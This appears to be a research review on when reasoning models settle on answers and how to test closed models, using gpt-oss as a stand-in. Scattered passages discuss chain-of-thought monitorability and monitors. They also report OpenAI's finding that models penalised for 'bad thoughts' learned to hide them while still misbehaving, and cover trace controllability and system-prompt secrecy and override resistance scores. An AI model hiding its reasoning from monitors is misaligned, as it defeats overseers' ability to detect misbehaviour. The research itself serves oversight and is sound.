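A probe may detect early that an answer will be wrong even if the model doesn't use that information. Yuan, Su and colleagues tested this in *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026), mostly on models without special training for reasoning. In Qwen2.5-3B, a linear probe separated right from wrong traces with an AUROC of 0.79 after the first step and 0.95 at the end. A classifier using only the words of the first step scored 0.59. The model rated its confidence at 4.87 out of 5 in right traces and 4.55 in wrong ones.

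The researchers then tried to use the signal to improve the answers of Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-7B:

- Removing the error direction from the activations raised accuracy by at most four percentage points, and the strongest setting cost the 3B model six.
- Choosing among 12 answers with the probe gave the 3B model 62% accuracy, compared with 75% for a majority vote.
- Asking the models to revise their answers lowered accuracy by three points.
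- Mixing activations from a right trace into a wrong one, in equal parts, reduced the 3B model's accuracy from 65% to zero.

Yuan and colleagues conclude that the signal is diagnostic and not causal. Their experiments show that the signal is hard to exploit, but they don't rule out a causal role. Choosing among finished answers tests the probe's usefulness but doesn't show whether the model relies on the same information. Mixing activations broke the model's output, so that result is weak evidence about any one signal. A gentler intervention, subtracting the error direction from activations, raised the 7B model's accuracy from 33% to 47% on problems it had solved only some of the time.

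*When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States* (Mehrafarin, Parekh and Konstas, 2026) found that replacing activations can change a model's answer. The researchers told two ordinary language models to answer grade-school word problems without showing any steps. They replaced one activation at a time with one from a step-by-step solution to the same problem. At least one replacement led to the right answer for over 99% of problems, but the researchers tried nearly every token at every other layer. Individual replacements succeeded about 18% to 35% of the time, depending on the layer. Many successful replacements also made the model write out its steps, so they may have restarted the reasoning instead of supplying the answer.

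Question difficulty is another explanation for early probe accuracy, since activations also contain information about how hard a problem is. In *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models*, David (2025) reports an AUROC of 0.84 after four reasoning tokens, using equal numbers of easy and hard MATH problems. One of the models, Qwen3-8B, solved 85% of the easy problems and 32% of the hard ones. With those rates, predicting from a problem's group alone would already score about 0.77. The probe scored 0.77 within the easy group and 0.72 within the hard group, so it detected more than the grouping. But David limited responses to 512 tokens, so the probe may partly have predicted which traces would finish within that limit.

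*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (Kirin, 2026) controlled for difficulty more directly in a 2.6-billion-parameter model that runs its layers four times per token. After 48 tokens of reasoning on logic questions, before any answer had appeared, a probe on the model's activations predicted whether the final answer would be correct with an AUROC of 0.683. A predictor using the model's token probabilities and simple facts about the question, such as its length and number of proof steps, reached 0.681. Combining these with the probe gave 0.734, but the increase could be due to chance.

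Difficulty could therefore account for much of what early probes detect, though Kirin makes no claim about the exact share. Some of the signal remained when the probe compared a right and a wrong response to the same question. It scored the right one higher in 74% of 73 such pairs. A simple classifier that read the same 48 tokens of text did equally well, so this information was also available in the text. Yuan and colleagues ran a similar check on an R1 distillation and found no significant difference, but they had only 14 questions with both right and wrong responses.

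These doubts apply mainly to probes for correctness. You can't tell from a question's difficulty whether the model will choose A or C, so difficulty can't explain how Boppana and colleagues predicted R1's answers.

### What should happen when a closed model can't reason first?

If R1 usually has its answer to a recall question before it starts reasoning, it should give much the same answer without the trace. The trace matters more on questions that take several steps. The ordinary models that Mehrafarin and colleagues tested scored 9% and 20% on word problems when answering directly, and 85% and 89% when writing out their steps. Closed models should therefore lose little accuracy on recall questions when they answer without reasoning first, and much more on multi-step ones. None of these papers makes this prediction about closed models, which is inferred from the open-model results.

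For each kind of question, the quantity to compare is

loss = accuracy with reasoning − accuracy without reasoning

The test should use recall questions and multi-step problems that the model, with reasoning, gets right about equally often. If it gets 98% of recall questions and 70% of multi-step ones right, the two losses in accuracy are hard to compare, because the recall questions may be too easy. Asking about obscure facts would make them harder. The multi-step problems also need to be long enough, since a large model may solve a short one without writing anything down.

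Even a clear difference in losses would be weak evidence for early commitment, because nearly any account of reasoning models predicts that multi-step problems benefit more from reasoning. The model's mistakes are better evidence. If it settles on an answer before it reasons, it should often give the same wrong answer with and without reasoning. On questions with four options, two wrong answers picked at random match a third of the time, so the match rate should be higher than that. It should also be higher than the rate between two different models of similar ability, because some wrong options are chosen more often than others.

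On questions that it could not answer correctly without reasoning, Gemma usually settled on its answer in the first quarter of its trace. So a closed model that works like Gemma should lose a lot of accuracy on such questions if it can't reason, but much less if it can reason briefly. One that works like gpt-oss-20b should need at least about half of its usual trace to recover most of the loss.

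## Can early answering be tested in closed models?

The obvious way to test these predictions is early answering, which means cutting a closed model's trace a quarter or half of the way through and making the model answer. Lanham, Chen and colleagues proposed this test in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) and ran it on a proprietary chat model with 175 billion parameters. They could do so because nearly all of them worked at Anthropic and the model wrote its reasoning in the visible reply.

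### The original test

Lanham and colleagues gave the model eight sets of multiple-choice questions and collected 100 pieces of reasoning for each question, averaging about four sentences. They cut each piece off after each sentence in turn, replaced the original with each shortened version, and asked the model for its most likely answer. For each share of the reasoning kept, they plotted how often this answer matched the one the model gave after its full reasoning.

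If the curve starts near 100%, the model would have given the same answer with little or no reasoning. Lanham and colleagues call such reasoning *post-hoc*. They summarise each curve by the area above it. Suppose the answers match 40% of the time with no reasoning, and 50%, 60%, 90% and 100% of the time after each of four sentences. With straight lines between the points, the area under the curve is 0.675 and the area above it is 0.325. An area of zero above the curve means the answer never changed.

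| Questions | Area over the curve | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra word problems) | 0.44 | 28% | 43% |
| LogiQA (logic questions) | 0.26 | 42% | 43% |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 0.12 | 68% | 71% |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 0.02 | 96% | 96% |

The reasoning changed the answer more than 60% of the time on AQuA and less than 10% of the time on ARC Easy. Later work on open models predicts a similar contrast between multi-step and recall questions. Accuracy is a poor replacement for agreement. On LogiQA, for example, the reasoning changed many answers, but about as many from right to wrong as from wrong to right, so accuracy hardly changed.

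Agreement can also be high when a model does use its reasoning. *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy* (2024) applied a related measure from Lanham and colleagues to three families of open models, and suggests that larger models may already have the knowledge in their weights that their reasoning spells out. Such a model would give the same answer with or without the text.

A later version of the test, in *LIFT* (2025), replaces agreement with the drop in the log-probability of the answer a when the researcher removes step i and everything after it:

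score(i) = log p(a | question, full trace) − log p(a | question, steps before i)

If the probability falls from 0.9 to 0.3, the score is ln 3, or about 1.1. This version can detect a weakening preference before the answer changes, but it needs token probabilities as well as the trace.

### What a closed API blocks

To test early answering, a researcher needs the raw trace, a way to return part of it to the model, and a way to make the model answer without reasoning further. Closed reasoning APIs don't provide the first two, and many current models don't allow the third either, because the researcher can't turn reasoning off.

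The second and third requirements can be met in more than one way. *Truncated Reasoning Under a Budget* (Wang, Xue and colleagues, 2026) used two forms of forced answering on seven reasoning models with readable traces. For five models, a new chat request with thinking switched off gave the question and the partial trace, labelled as the model's own unfinished reasoning, and asked for an answer letter and a confidence rating. For the other two, gpt-oss-120b and GLM-5.3 Flash, a raw completion request put the partial trace in the reasoning channel, closed the channel and began the reply with "Answer:", leaving the model at most four tokens.

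Only the chat form could work on a closed model, and only with another model's trace or with reasoning from the closed model's own visible reply. It would therefore help to know how often the two forms give the same answer, but the study doesn't report this because no model received both.

Wang, Xue and colleagues' results allow an indirect comparison of the chat and raw completion forms of the request. They also gave the end of each partial trace to Jev, a separate model that chooses among options without writing text. On questions cut at 1,500 tokens, forced answers were 6.9 percentage points less accurate than Jev's in the five models that received the chat form, and 12.8 points less accurate in the two that received the raw completion form. The form of the request or the choice of models could explain the difference. To separate them, a researcher would have to send both forms to one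 model at the same cuts, and repeat each form to see how often the answers vary.

Jev's advantage also makes wrong forced answers harder to interpret. On the cut questions, Jev scored 65% and the original models 56%, so a model may answer wrongly from a trace that Jev can use to answer correctly. But Jev also averaged 68% over the full set of questions with no trace, compared with 53% for the reasoning models, so part of its lead comes from prior knowledge.

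### Asking for the answer alone

Without access to the trace, a researcher can tell the model to give only its answer. This is meant to measure accuracy with no reasoning, the left end of the early-answering curve. It can't show what happens partway through the reasoning. If hidden reasoning is on, the instruction may shorten only the visible reply, so the test makes sense only with hidden reasoning off.

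Even then, models often reason in the reply. In *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026) compared two kinds of direct answer in 29 open-weight models. For a *requested* answer, they told the model to give only the final answer. For a *forced* answer, they prefilled the start of the answer and stopped the model after at most 16 more tokens.

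On MATH-500, 43% of the requested answers ran past 16 tokens, and about two-thirds of these long answers contained a step of reasoning. The long answers were right 38% of the time, compared with 18% for forced answers and 47% for answers with step-by-step reasoning on the same questions. Even when the researchers forbade any working "under any circumstances", about a third of the replies were long.

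They also tested a closed model, Alibaba's Qwen4-Max, with its reasoning mode off. Its interface accepts prefill, so they could obtain both requested and forced answers. On 398 MATH-500 questions, 79% of its requested answers were long, and every long answer in a sample of 80 contained reasoning. Asking it to reason step by step raised accuracy by 2.7 points over requested answers and by 16.0 points over forced ones. A researcher with only the requested answers would have concluded that Qwen4-Max hardly needs written reasoning for competition mathematics.

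Ariel and colleagues estimate the dilution with a simple formula:

gain over requested answers ≈ (1 − w) × gain over forced answers

Here w is the share of requested answers that are long. For Qwen4-Max, the formula gives 0.21 × 16.0, or about 3.4 points, close to the measured 2.7. It assumes that long answers score like step-by-step ones and short answers like forced ones. The formula worked less well on some other benchmarks, and failed on one where correct answers were often long names.

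The models also wrote long answers more often on questions they found hard, with the odds rising by about 11% for each ten-point increase in difficulty. The supposed baseline therefore includes reasoning mostly on the questions where removing it would have hurt performance most.

With prefill, researchers could also run the original test on Qwen4-Max's visible reasoning by adding the opening of an answer after each cut. Ariel and colleagues did not try this. As with older Claude models, the hidden traces might behave differently from the visible reasoning.

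### Turning reasoning off or down

Where a provider allows it, switching reasoning off removes the hidden trace. As with a requested answer, this gives only one point, at the left end of the curve, and the model may still reason in its reply, as Qwen4-Max does. The developer may also have trained the model to answer differently in this mode, so its answers may not match those the reasoning mode would have given at the start of its reasoning.

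If a model always reasons, the closest setting is its lowest effort level. This tests how well the model does with a shorter trace that it completes, rather than with the beginning of a longer one. On 66666, a high-effort trace cut after a quarter of its length might stop at "so that makes 20 bits", before any doubt appears. In a low-effort trace of the same length, the model might immediately convert the number to decimal and reach 19, or it might answer 20 without checking. Neither result shows what the model would have answered a quarter of the way through the longer trace.

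*Seeing Right, Writing Wrong* (Zhang, 2026) measured how often models still reason at their lowest effort settings. The questions asked which of two overlapping shapes was in front. On clear images, Claude Opus 5.5 used hidden reasoning in 23% of calls at "minimal" effort, and GPT-6 Astra did so in 0.3% of calls at "low". On harder images with blur, low contrast and thin overlaps, the rates rose to 90% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 29% for GPT-6 Astra. Gemini 4 Argon rejected the low setting. Qwen3.8-Max, which accepts "none", used no reasoning tokens.

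On the clear images, Claude's accuracy was 94% at the lowest effort setting and 99% at high effort. On the harder images, its accuracy was the same at both settings. Claude still reasoned in nine out of ten of the low-effort calls, so the equal scores don't rule out a benefit from reasoning on difficult images. If those calls had scored like high-effort ones, a 20-point loss in the calls without reasoning would have lowered overall accuracy by only 2 points.

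Keeping only the calls with zero reported reasoning tokens would make reasoning look less useful than it is, because the model controls when it skips reasoning and is more likely to do so on easy questions.

### Setting a tight output limit

An output limit cuts off a trace without making the model answer. Unless the model knows about the limit, the share of runs that finish within 2,000 tokens is just the share that needed no more than that, which the token counts already show.

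In *PBEBench*, Naik, Prakam and colleagues (2025) tried to make gpt-oss-120b answer before it had finished reasoning. They let the model reason up to a token budget. If it hadn't finished, they ran it again with an added sentence, in the model's own voice, saying that it would stop reasoning and give its final answer. The model wrote that it needed to produce a final answer, then kept reasoning. Adding markers for the end of the reasoning or moving the sentence to the user's message made no difference. When they limited the second run to 300 tokens, the share of empty outputs rose from 11% to 77%.

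They conclude that this model's reasoning can't be cut separately from its total output. That seems too strong, because Wang, Xue and colleagues got answers from gpt-oss-120b by closing its reasoning channel in a raw completion request. The failure probably came from how the added text fitted into the model's format. Users of a closed API have even less control over that format.

Discarding the empty responses and scoring the rest is also unsafe. Naik and colleagues tested gpt-oss-20b at high effort on CLUTRR, a set of questions about family relationships in short stories. With a limit of 8,192 tokens, 25% of responses were empty and 61% of the others were right. With 32,768 tokens, 8% were empty, but accuracy among the others fell to 58%, because the tighter limit had mainly removed questions the model was less likely to get right.

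### Returning the visible reasoning

Zhang came closer to the original test by having models write their reasoning in the visible reply. Zhang removed the conclusion, returned the rest as the model's earlier message, and asked for only the answer letter. In half of the trials, Zhang also replaced the original image with one that showed the shapes in reverse order. A model that answered from its written reasoning would give the same answer for both images.

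Three of the six models that Zhang tested through APIs, Qwen3.8-Max, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and HY4, did almost exactly that. Zhang had requested no hidden reasoning from these three. Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon followed the new image instead. Claude used hidden reasoning every time it saw a replaced image, and GPT-6 Astra did so in 145 of 150 cases on the harder images. These models were starting a new round of reasoning with some old text in their context, so their answers can't show what the old text alone would have led to.

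Hidden reasoning may not explain the whole difference. On an easier set, GPT-6 Astra used no reasoning tokens for either image in 59 pairs and still followed the new image every time. But the model itself determined when to skip reasoning, so these were probably the clearest pairs.

### Low and high effort in GPT-6 Luna

Wang, Xue and colleagues also report accuracies for GPT-6 Luna, a closed OpenAI model released in September 2026, at four effort settings. Of their benchmarks, MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, is the closest to a recall test, and GPQA Diamond is the multi-step test. Their paper does not label the benchmarks this way, and some MedQA questions also require reasoning about a patient's case. The token counts include the visible answer.

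| Effort | MedQA accuracy | MedQA tokens | GPQA Diamond accuracy | GPQA Diamond tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.4% | 66 | 64.9% | 123 |
| Low | 95.0% | 176 | 85.1% | 559 |
| Medium | 95.4% | 243 | 88.1% | 1,207 |
| High | 95.6% | 311 | 88.1% | 2,006 |

Reducing effort from high to low lowers the score by 0.6 points on MedQA and 3.0 on GPQA Diamond. The difference between the two drops is in the predicted direction but too small to mean much, since 3.0 points is a net change of six questions out of 194. The contrast is clear when effort goes from high to none, which lowers the score by 4.2 points on MedQA and 23.2 on GPQA Diamond.

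The true contrast may be larger, because Luna seems to have reasoned in its replies at "none". Those replies averaged 123 tokens on GPQA Diamond, though an answer letter takes only a few. In another part of the study, Luna answered at the same setting with a 48-token limit and an instruction to show no work, and averaged 55% over five benchmarks. In the effort comparison, it averaged 63% at "none" over four of those five. The fifth, MMLU-Pro, would account for the gap only if Luna had scored about 24% on it.

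However, the contrast depends partly on how it is measured. Luna made few mistakes on MedQA even without hidden reasoning, so it had little room to improve. High effort removed about half of its errors on MedQA and two-thirds on GPQA Diamond, and those fractions are much closer than 4 points and 23. On MedXpertQA, a harder medical test, Luna lost 10.6 points without reasoning, so the loss isn't always small on tests of medical knowledge.

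### Would the contrast show that a model settles early?

The Luna results are consistent with early commitment on recall questions, but Luna may simply need less reasoning on MedQA. Its individual wrong answers would be better evidence than its accuracy, which can hide many changes in individual answers, as it did on LogiQA.

The low-effort results are even weaker evidence of where in a trace the model settles on its answer. On GPQA Diamond, low effort used 28% as many tokens as high effort and recovered 87% of the gain in accuracy. A model that settles early, as Gemma often did in the first quarter of its trace, could produce this result, but so could one that settles late. Suppose a model needs ten steps for a problem. At high effort, it spreads them over 2,000 tokens, with long checks in between, and reaches its answer only at the end. At low effort, it writes the same ten steps in 560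 tokens. Its accuracy would be similar at both settings, even though it doesn't settle early in the longer trace.

Researchers could measure how often low effort is misleading in this way by using an open model with effort settings, such as gpt-oss-120b. They would give it the same questions at low and high effort, cut each high-effort trace at the length of the low-effort one, and force an answer. If the forced answers matched the low-effort answers about as often as two low-effort runs match each other, low effort would be a reasonable substitute for early answering in that model. Wang, Xue and colleagues cut gpt-oss-120b's traces at many lengths, but they ran it only at high effort.

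## How well does gpt-oss represent OpenAI's closed reasoning models?

Researchers can learn about a closed model from an experiment on gpt-oss-120b only if the two models reason similarly. OpenAI's closed models are the most likely match. The company released gpt-oss-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-20b on 5 August 2025, and compared them with its closed reasoning models o3, o3-mini and o4-mini.

### What OpenAI has documented

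OpenAI trained both gpt-oss models with reinforcement learning techniques similar to those it used for o3, according to its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). OpenAI's release post, *Introducing gpt-oss* (2025), compares the process to o4-mini's and says the models first learned from example responses, then went through a large amount of reinforcement learning. This training is closer to that of the closed models than the training of R1 distillations, which many white-box studies use and which learned to reason only by imitating another model's traces.

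The models use a chat format called harmony, which assigns every message to a channel. The reasoning trace goes in the "analysis" channel, most tool calls in "commentary" and the answer in "final". Developers can give gpt-oss the same kinds of system and developer messages as OpenAI's closed models. It also has the same low, medium and high effort levels as the o-series, which includes o3 and o4-mini.

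The gpt-oss tokenizer is the one used by GPT-4o and o4-mini, plus some tokens for the chat format. A thousand reasoning tokens should therefore hold about as much text in gpt-oss as in o4-mini.

OpenAI also says that it did not directly optimise the traces of either gpt-oss model, and that this has been its practice since o1-preview. Its earlier research had found that models penalised for "bad thoughts" could learn to hide them and still misbehave. Deliberative alignment, which OpenAI used to train gpt-oss, is a partial exception. It teaches a model to reason about safety policies before it answers, which the o-series models also do, according to OpenAI's *o3 and o4-mini System Card* (2025). *Monitoring Monitorability*, an OpenAI study by Guan, Wang and colleagues, notes that one step of this training rewards the content of the trace. That step probably matters more for requests that raise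 safety issues than for problems like 66666.

gpt-oss is unusually useful because it shares a maker, an interface and a documented training approach with OpenAI's closed models. It also has an effort setting, as do other open-weight models. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026) lists six that have one, including versions of DeepSeek V4 and GLM 5.2. A researcher can send one set of prompts to gpt-oss and a closed OpenAI model at the same named effort level, then look inside gpt-oss to see how it produced its answers.

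### What OpenAI has not documented

OpenAI describes the training data for gpt-oss only as trillions of tokens of text, mostly English, with a focus on science, programming and general knowledge. It is no more specific about o3 and o4-mini, which were also trained on images. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report*, part of an index of how much AI developers disclose, gives the company 0 for explaining how it acquired its data. Outsiders therefore can't tell how much the models' training sets overlap.

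OpenAI does not mention distillation in the model card or the release post, and it does not say who or what wrote the example responses used in the first stage of training. If o3 wrote them, gpt-oss may have learned o3's style of reasoning without its internal mechanisms. Kou and colleagues found that models readily learn to use the word "wait" by imitation, so similar traces would be weak evidence of similar mechanisms.

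The sizes are known only for the open models:

| | gpt-oss-20b | gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | 20.9 billion | 116.8 billion |
| Parameters used for each token | 3.6 billion | 5.1 billion |
| Layers | 24 | 36 |
| Experts in each layer | 32 | 128 |

Both gpt-oss models are mixture-of-experts models. Each layer contains many small subnetworks, called experts, and uses only four of them for each token. Training the larger model took 2.1 million hours on H100 chips, but OpenAI doesn't say how much of that went into reinforcement learning. Without the same figures for o3 and o4-mini, nobody outside the company can tell how well results from gpt-oss apply to those models.

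### Accuracy and effort

The model card gives accuracy at each effort level. None of the scores below involves web search or a programming tool.

| Test | 120b, low | Medium | High | 20b, low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 50.4% | 80.0% | 92.5% | 37.1% | 72.1% | 91.7% |
| GPQA Diamond | 67.1% | 73.1% | 80.1% | 56.8% | 66.0% | 71.5% |
| MMLU | 85.9% | 88.0% | 90.0% | 80.4% | 84.0% | 85.3% |

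Extra effort helps much more on competition mathematics than on MMLU, which mostly tests recall. GPT-6 Luna showed a similar contrast between GPQA Diamond and medical questions. But the same effort label can have quite different effects on two OpenAI models. Going from low to high effort raised gpt-oss-120b's score on GPQA Diamond by 13 points and Luna's by only 3. Luna had less room to improve, since it scored 85.1% at low effort, but high effort also cut its errors by only 20%, compared with 40% for gpt-oss-120b.

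The gpt-oss card does not include a matching set of scores for o3 and o4-mini, so the direct comparisons mostly use one setting per model. In the table below, the closed models' scores on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions, come from a list in timkellogg.me's *Bluesky Thread* (2025). The o3 score on SimpleQA, a test of factual recall, comes from o3's system card.

| Test | gpt-oss-20b | gpt-oss-120b | o4-mini | o3 |
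|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | 17.3% | 19.0% | 17.7% | 24.9% |
| MMLU in 14 other languages, high effort | 75.7% | 81.3% | 85.2% | 88.8% |
| SimpleQA | 6.7% | 16.8% | 23.4% | 49% |
| Keeping the system prompt secret | 88.1% | 83.2% | 99.3% | Not given |
| Resisting a user's attempt to override the system message | 63.9% | 78.0% | 91.7% | Not given |

On difficult reasoning with tools, gpt-oss-120b is about level with o4-mini. It has much less factual knowledge than o3 and is worse than o4-mini at prioritizing system messages over user messages. The knowledge gap matters for white-box work because Boppana and colleagues found that larger models tend to settle on an answer earlier on recall questions. gpt-oss could therefore need its trace for a question that o3 can answer from memory.

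Some comparisons depend on which OpenAI document a researcher uses. On PersonQA, a set of questions about people, the gpt-oss card reports that gpt-oss-120b gave false answers 49% of the time and o4-mini 36%. The earlier card for o4-mini reports a rate of 48%, almost equal to that of gpt-oss-120b. OpenAI does not explain the change. o4-mini's share of right answers is the same in both cards, so it must have declined to answer more often in the later test.

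Token counts are harder to compare because OpenAI plots gpt-oss's response length against accuracy at each effort level, but the model card has no such chart for o3 or o4-mini. One of the few exact figures is gpt-oss-20b's average of more than 20,000 reasoning tokens per AIME problem.

### Monitorability and controllability

OpenAI can read its closed models' raw traces, so it can compare properties that outsiders can't measure. Guan and colleagues tested *monitorability*, which is how well a second model, the monitor, can predict some fact about a model's behaviour from what it can observe. For example, the monitor might read a trace and judge whether a hint affected the answer. The basic score is

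g-mean² = (share of real cases the monitor detects) × (share of other cases it correctly clears)

A monitor that detects 90% of real cases and clears 80% of the others scores 0.72, while a coin flip scores 0.25. Guan and colleagues adjust the formula for tests with hints, because a model may choose the hinted answer without needing the hint.

The tests covered GPT-5 Thinking, o3, o3-mini, o4-mini and three models from other companies, but not gpt-oss. Longer traces were generally easier to monitor. For a given trace length, o3-mini was the easiest to monitor, followed by GPT-5 Thinking. o3 and o4-mini scored about the same as Kimi K2 Thinking and a small R1 distillation of Qwen3. Since an open model from another company can match o3 on this measure, a similar score for gpt-oss would not show that the similarity came from its relation to o3.

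Outsiders can now try to fill the gap, because OpenAI has released most of the test datasets and the code for computing the scores (Guan, Wang and colleagues, *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, 2026). OpenAI has also added results to the system cards of o3 and several GPT-5 models, but it does not list gpt-oss among them. A researcher who runs the public tests on gpt-oss should use the same monitor as OpenAI and compare traces of similar length. Model size could still affect the result. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reports that a small model at high reasoning effort can be about as capable as a larger one at low effort, and easier to monitor.

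*Controllability* is how well a model can control what it writes in its trace. The release post gives no score for gpt-oss-120b, but it gives an example in which a developer instruction forbade the model to say "5" in any form. The model avoided the number in its answers but used the word "five" freely in its traces. OpenAI says the model often disobeys instructions in this way while reasoning. Outsiders can't check a closed model for the same behaviour.

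### Quirks of gpt-oss as a research subject

OpenAI documents no setting that turns gpt-oss's reasoning off, and Naik and colleagues found that asking the model to stop may not work. Fine-tuning can also damage a model's ability to answer directly. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) trained models from three companies, including gpt-oss-20b, to reason in Greek. They report that the switch between reasoning and direct answers stopped working when every training example included a trace.

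gpt-oss does not always score higher with more reasoning effort. When effort was raised from medium to high, gpt-oss-20b's score fell from 42.6% to 38.0% on Tau-Bench Airline, a simulated customer-service job, and from 12.9% to 10.8% on HealthBench Hard, a set of difficult health conversations. gpt-oss-120b improved on both tests. OpenAI gives no margins of error, so the falls may be chance, but researchers can't assume that high-effort answers are better.

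The results may also depend on how researchers run the model. *Is GPT-OSS Good?* (2025) found that gpt-oss-20b beat gpt-oss-120b on MMLU, whereas OpenAI found the larger model four to six points ahead at every effort level. OpenAI warns that the models perform at their best only with the correct chat format. A wrong format could explain this reversal, but so could other differences between the tests.

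The attention design of gpt-oss limits some white-box methods. In every other layer, a head can look back only 128 tokens, or a few sentences, so a receiver head that links a late step to a plan thousands of tokens earlier could exist only in the other half of the layers. OpenAI has not published the architecture of its closed reasoning models, so a map of these heads in gpt-oss may not correspond to anything in o3.

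Outsiders could use token counts to test whether a closed OpenAI model shares another quirk of the open models. Before fine-tuning, the models that Kirouane and Petrocheilos studied never reasoned in Greek, even when the question was in Greek. Greek takes 2.3 to 2.5 times as many tokens per word as English in all three model families. If a closed OpenAI model with a similar tokenizer also reasons in English, it should use about as many reasoning tokens on a Greek question as on its English translation. If it reasons in Greek in a similar number of words, it should use more than twice as many tokens on the Greek question. This prediction is an inference from the open-model results, not a published one.

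### The case for o3 and o4-mini

The best argument for using gpt-oss as a stand-in is that OpenAI trained it with reinforcement learning techniques similar to those it used for o3 and o4-mini. Reinforcement learning strengthens the internal processes that lead to right answers, so features that come from this training, such as how a model decides when to stop, are the most likely to be shared. Cheng and colleagues found a link between confidence and stopping in their two models trained with reinforcement learning, but not in the R1 distillation. This fits the argument, although three models are too few to be sure.

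Similar accuracy adds little to the argument. Models from other companies also score close to o4-mini, and different mechanisms can produce the same score.

Comparing the two sizes of gpt-oss is one way to check how far a finding extends. OpenAI trained both with the same method and format, but gpt-oss-120b has almost six times as many parameters as gpt-oss-20b. If a mechanism appears only in the smaller model, there is little reason to expect it in o3. If it appears in both, it is at least not limited to one size. Existing studies of when these models settle on an answer don't allow this comparison, because Boppana and colleagues used the larger model, Scalena and colleagues used the smaller one, and their methods differed.

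gpt-oss may represent OpenAI's closed models less well in architecture than in training. Dylan Patel, founder of the research firm SemiAnalysis, said that OpenAI built gpt-oss only from publicly known components to avoid revealing the techniques behind its closed models (Fortune, 2025). OpenAI says it trained gpt-oss with its most advanced training techniques. Both statements could be true if the closed models differ from gpt-oss mainly in architecture. In that case, findings about how gpt-oss behaves over a reasoning trace should transfer to the closed models better than findings about a particular attention head or layer.

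### The case against GPT-6-class models

GPT-6 Astra came out in September 2026, 13 months after gpt-oss, and OpenAI's measurements suggest that its reasoning had changed. In its safety overview, OpenAI says Astra is less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier closed model. According to the model card, quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, the decline holds "across most output token lengths", so shorter traces can't fully explain it.

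Forkast reports that controllability, by contrast, rose from 16.1% in GPT-5.6 Sol to 60.9% in Astra. Astra thus differs from gpt-oss-120b, which often fails to follow instructions about what to write in its trace. Studies of which sentences matter in gpt-oss's traces may therefore be a poor guide to Astra's.

Forkast also reports that Astra uses *recurrent depth*: it passes its activations through some layers repeatedly before it writes a token, so it can do more of its reasoning without writing any text. In gpt-oss, activations go through each layer once per token, so a chain of steps too long for one pass has to go through the written trace. If Forkast is right, a researcher who finds that gpt-oss settles on an answer at a certain sentence can't assume that Astra needs to write a sentence for that step.

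These objections are strongest for Astra, and they don't show that every closed model since gpt-oss has changed as much. GPT-5.6 Sol, almost a year newer than gpt-oss, still had low controllability. Some findings could also still hold if the architecture changed, such as the finding that models tend to need less reasoning for recall than for multi-step problems. But that pattern appears in so many models that a researcher would hardly need gpt-oss to predict it.

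### A paired test

A useful test would check whether looking inside gpt-oss helps predict a closed model's behaviour better than comparing the two models' answers does. The design proposed below draws on the studies above, none of which has carried it out.

The researcher writes 200 multi-step problems that require little factual knowledge. The names and numbers are new because familiar content can affect performance even on questions that supply all the necessary facts. Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026) found in *MemoReason* that gpt-oss-20b did 7 points worse on reasoning questions about a document when they replaced its real people, places and dates with invented ones.

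For each problem, gpt-oss-120b produces 20 high-effort traces. The researcher cuts each trace after 28% of its tokens, closes the reasoning channel and makes the model answer. The 28% matches GPT-6 Luna's ratio of low-effort to high-effort tokens on GPQA Diamond. The *settling score* is the share of the forced answers that match the final answer of the same full trace.

The closed model then answers each problem 20 times at low effort and 20 times at high effort. For each problem, the researcher calculates

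effort sensitivity = (agreement between two high-effort runs) − (agreement between a low-effort and a high-effort run)

If two high-effort runs agree 90% of the time, and a low-effort run agrees with a high-effort one 60% of the time, the sensitivity is 0.30. The test needs only the closed model's final answers, and would take about 10 million output tokens if that model used as many as Luna did on GPQA Diamond.

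If gpt-oss is a good stand-in, the closed model should be less sensitive to reasoning effort on problems where gpt-oss settles on an answer early. Easy problems would produce this pattern in almost any pair of models. The researcher should therefore measure the correlation after controlling for gpt-oss's accuracy and effort sensitivity, both of which can be measured without truncating its traces. Any remaining correlation reflects information that is available only from the traces.

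With 200 problems, the test has about an 80% chance of detecting a remaining correlation of −0.2. An estimate of −0.05 or higher would rule out a correlation that strong and count against using gpt-oss as a stand-in. But the test might also fail because the scores are too noisy, or because low effort has little in common with a trace cut short. To check for these problems, the researcher should first use the settling scores from gpt-oss-120b to predict the effort sensitivity of gpt-oss-20b. If that prediction fails even though OpenAI trained both models in the same way, a failure on the closed model would be only weak evidence against the stand-in.

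The researcher should also compute settling scores from another company's open model, such as GLM-5.3 Flash. If those scores predict the closed model's sensitivity as well as gpt-oss's do, the finding may apply to reasoning models in general, but gpt-oss's connection to OpenAI gives it no advantage in predicting it.

OpenAI's card for o3 and o4-mini now lists them as no longer in production, so the models with the closest documented link to gpt-oss may be unavailable. Luna and Astra would be good replacements because the researcher could compare the two. If the settling scores predicted Luna's sensitivity but not Astra's, that would be consistent with gpt-oss having become a poor guide to Astra in particular.

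## What have laboratories found inside their own closed models?

Developers have the weights and raw traces of their own closed models, so they can use any white-box method on them. Their reports are the only direct evidence of whether a mechanism found in an open model also exists in a closed one, but outsiders cannot repeat the experiments. Anthropic has published more about Claude's activations, and OpenAI more about what its models write in their traces.

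### Planning and arithmetic in Claude 3.5 Haiku

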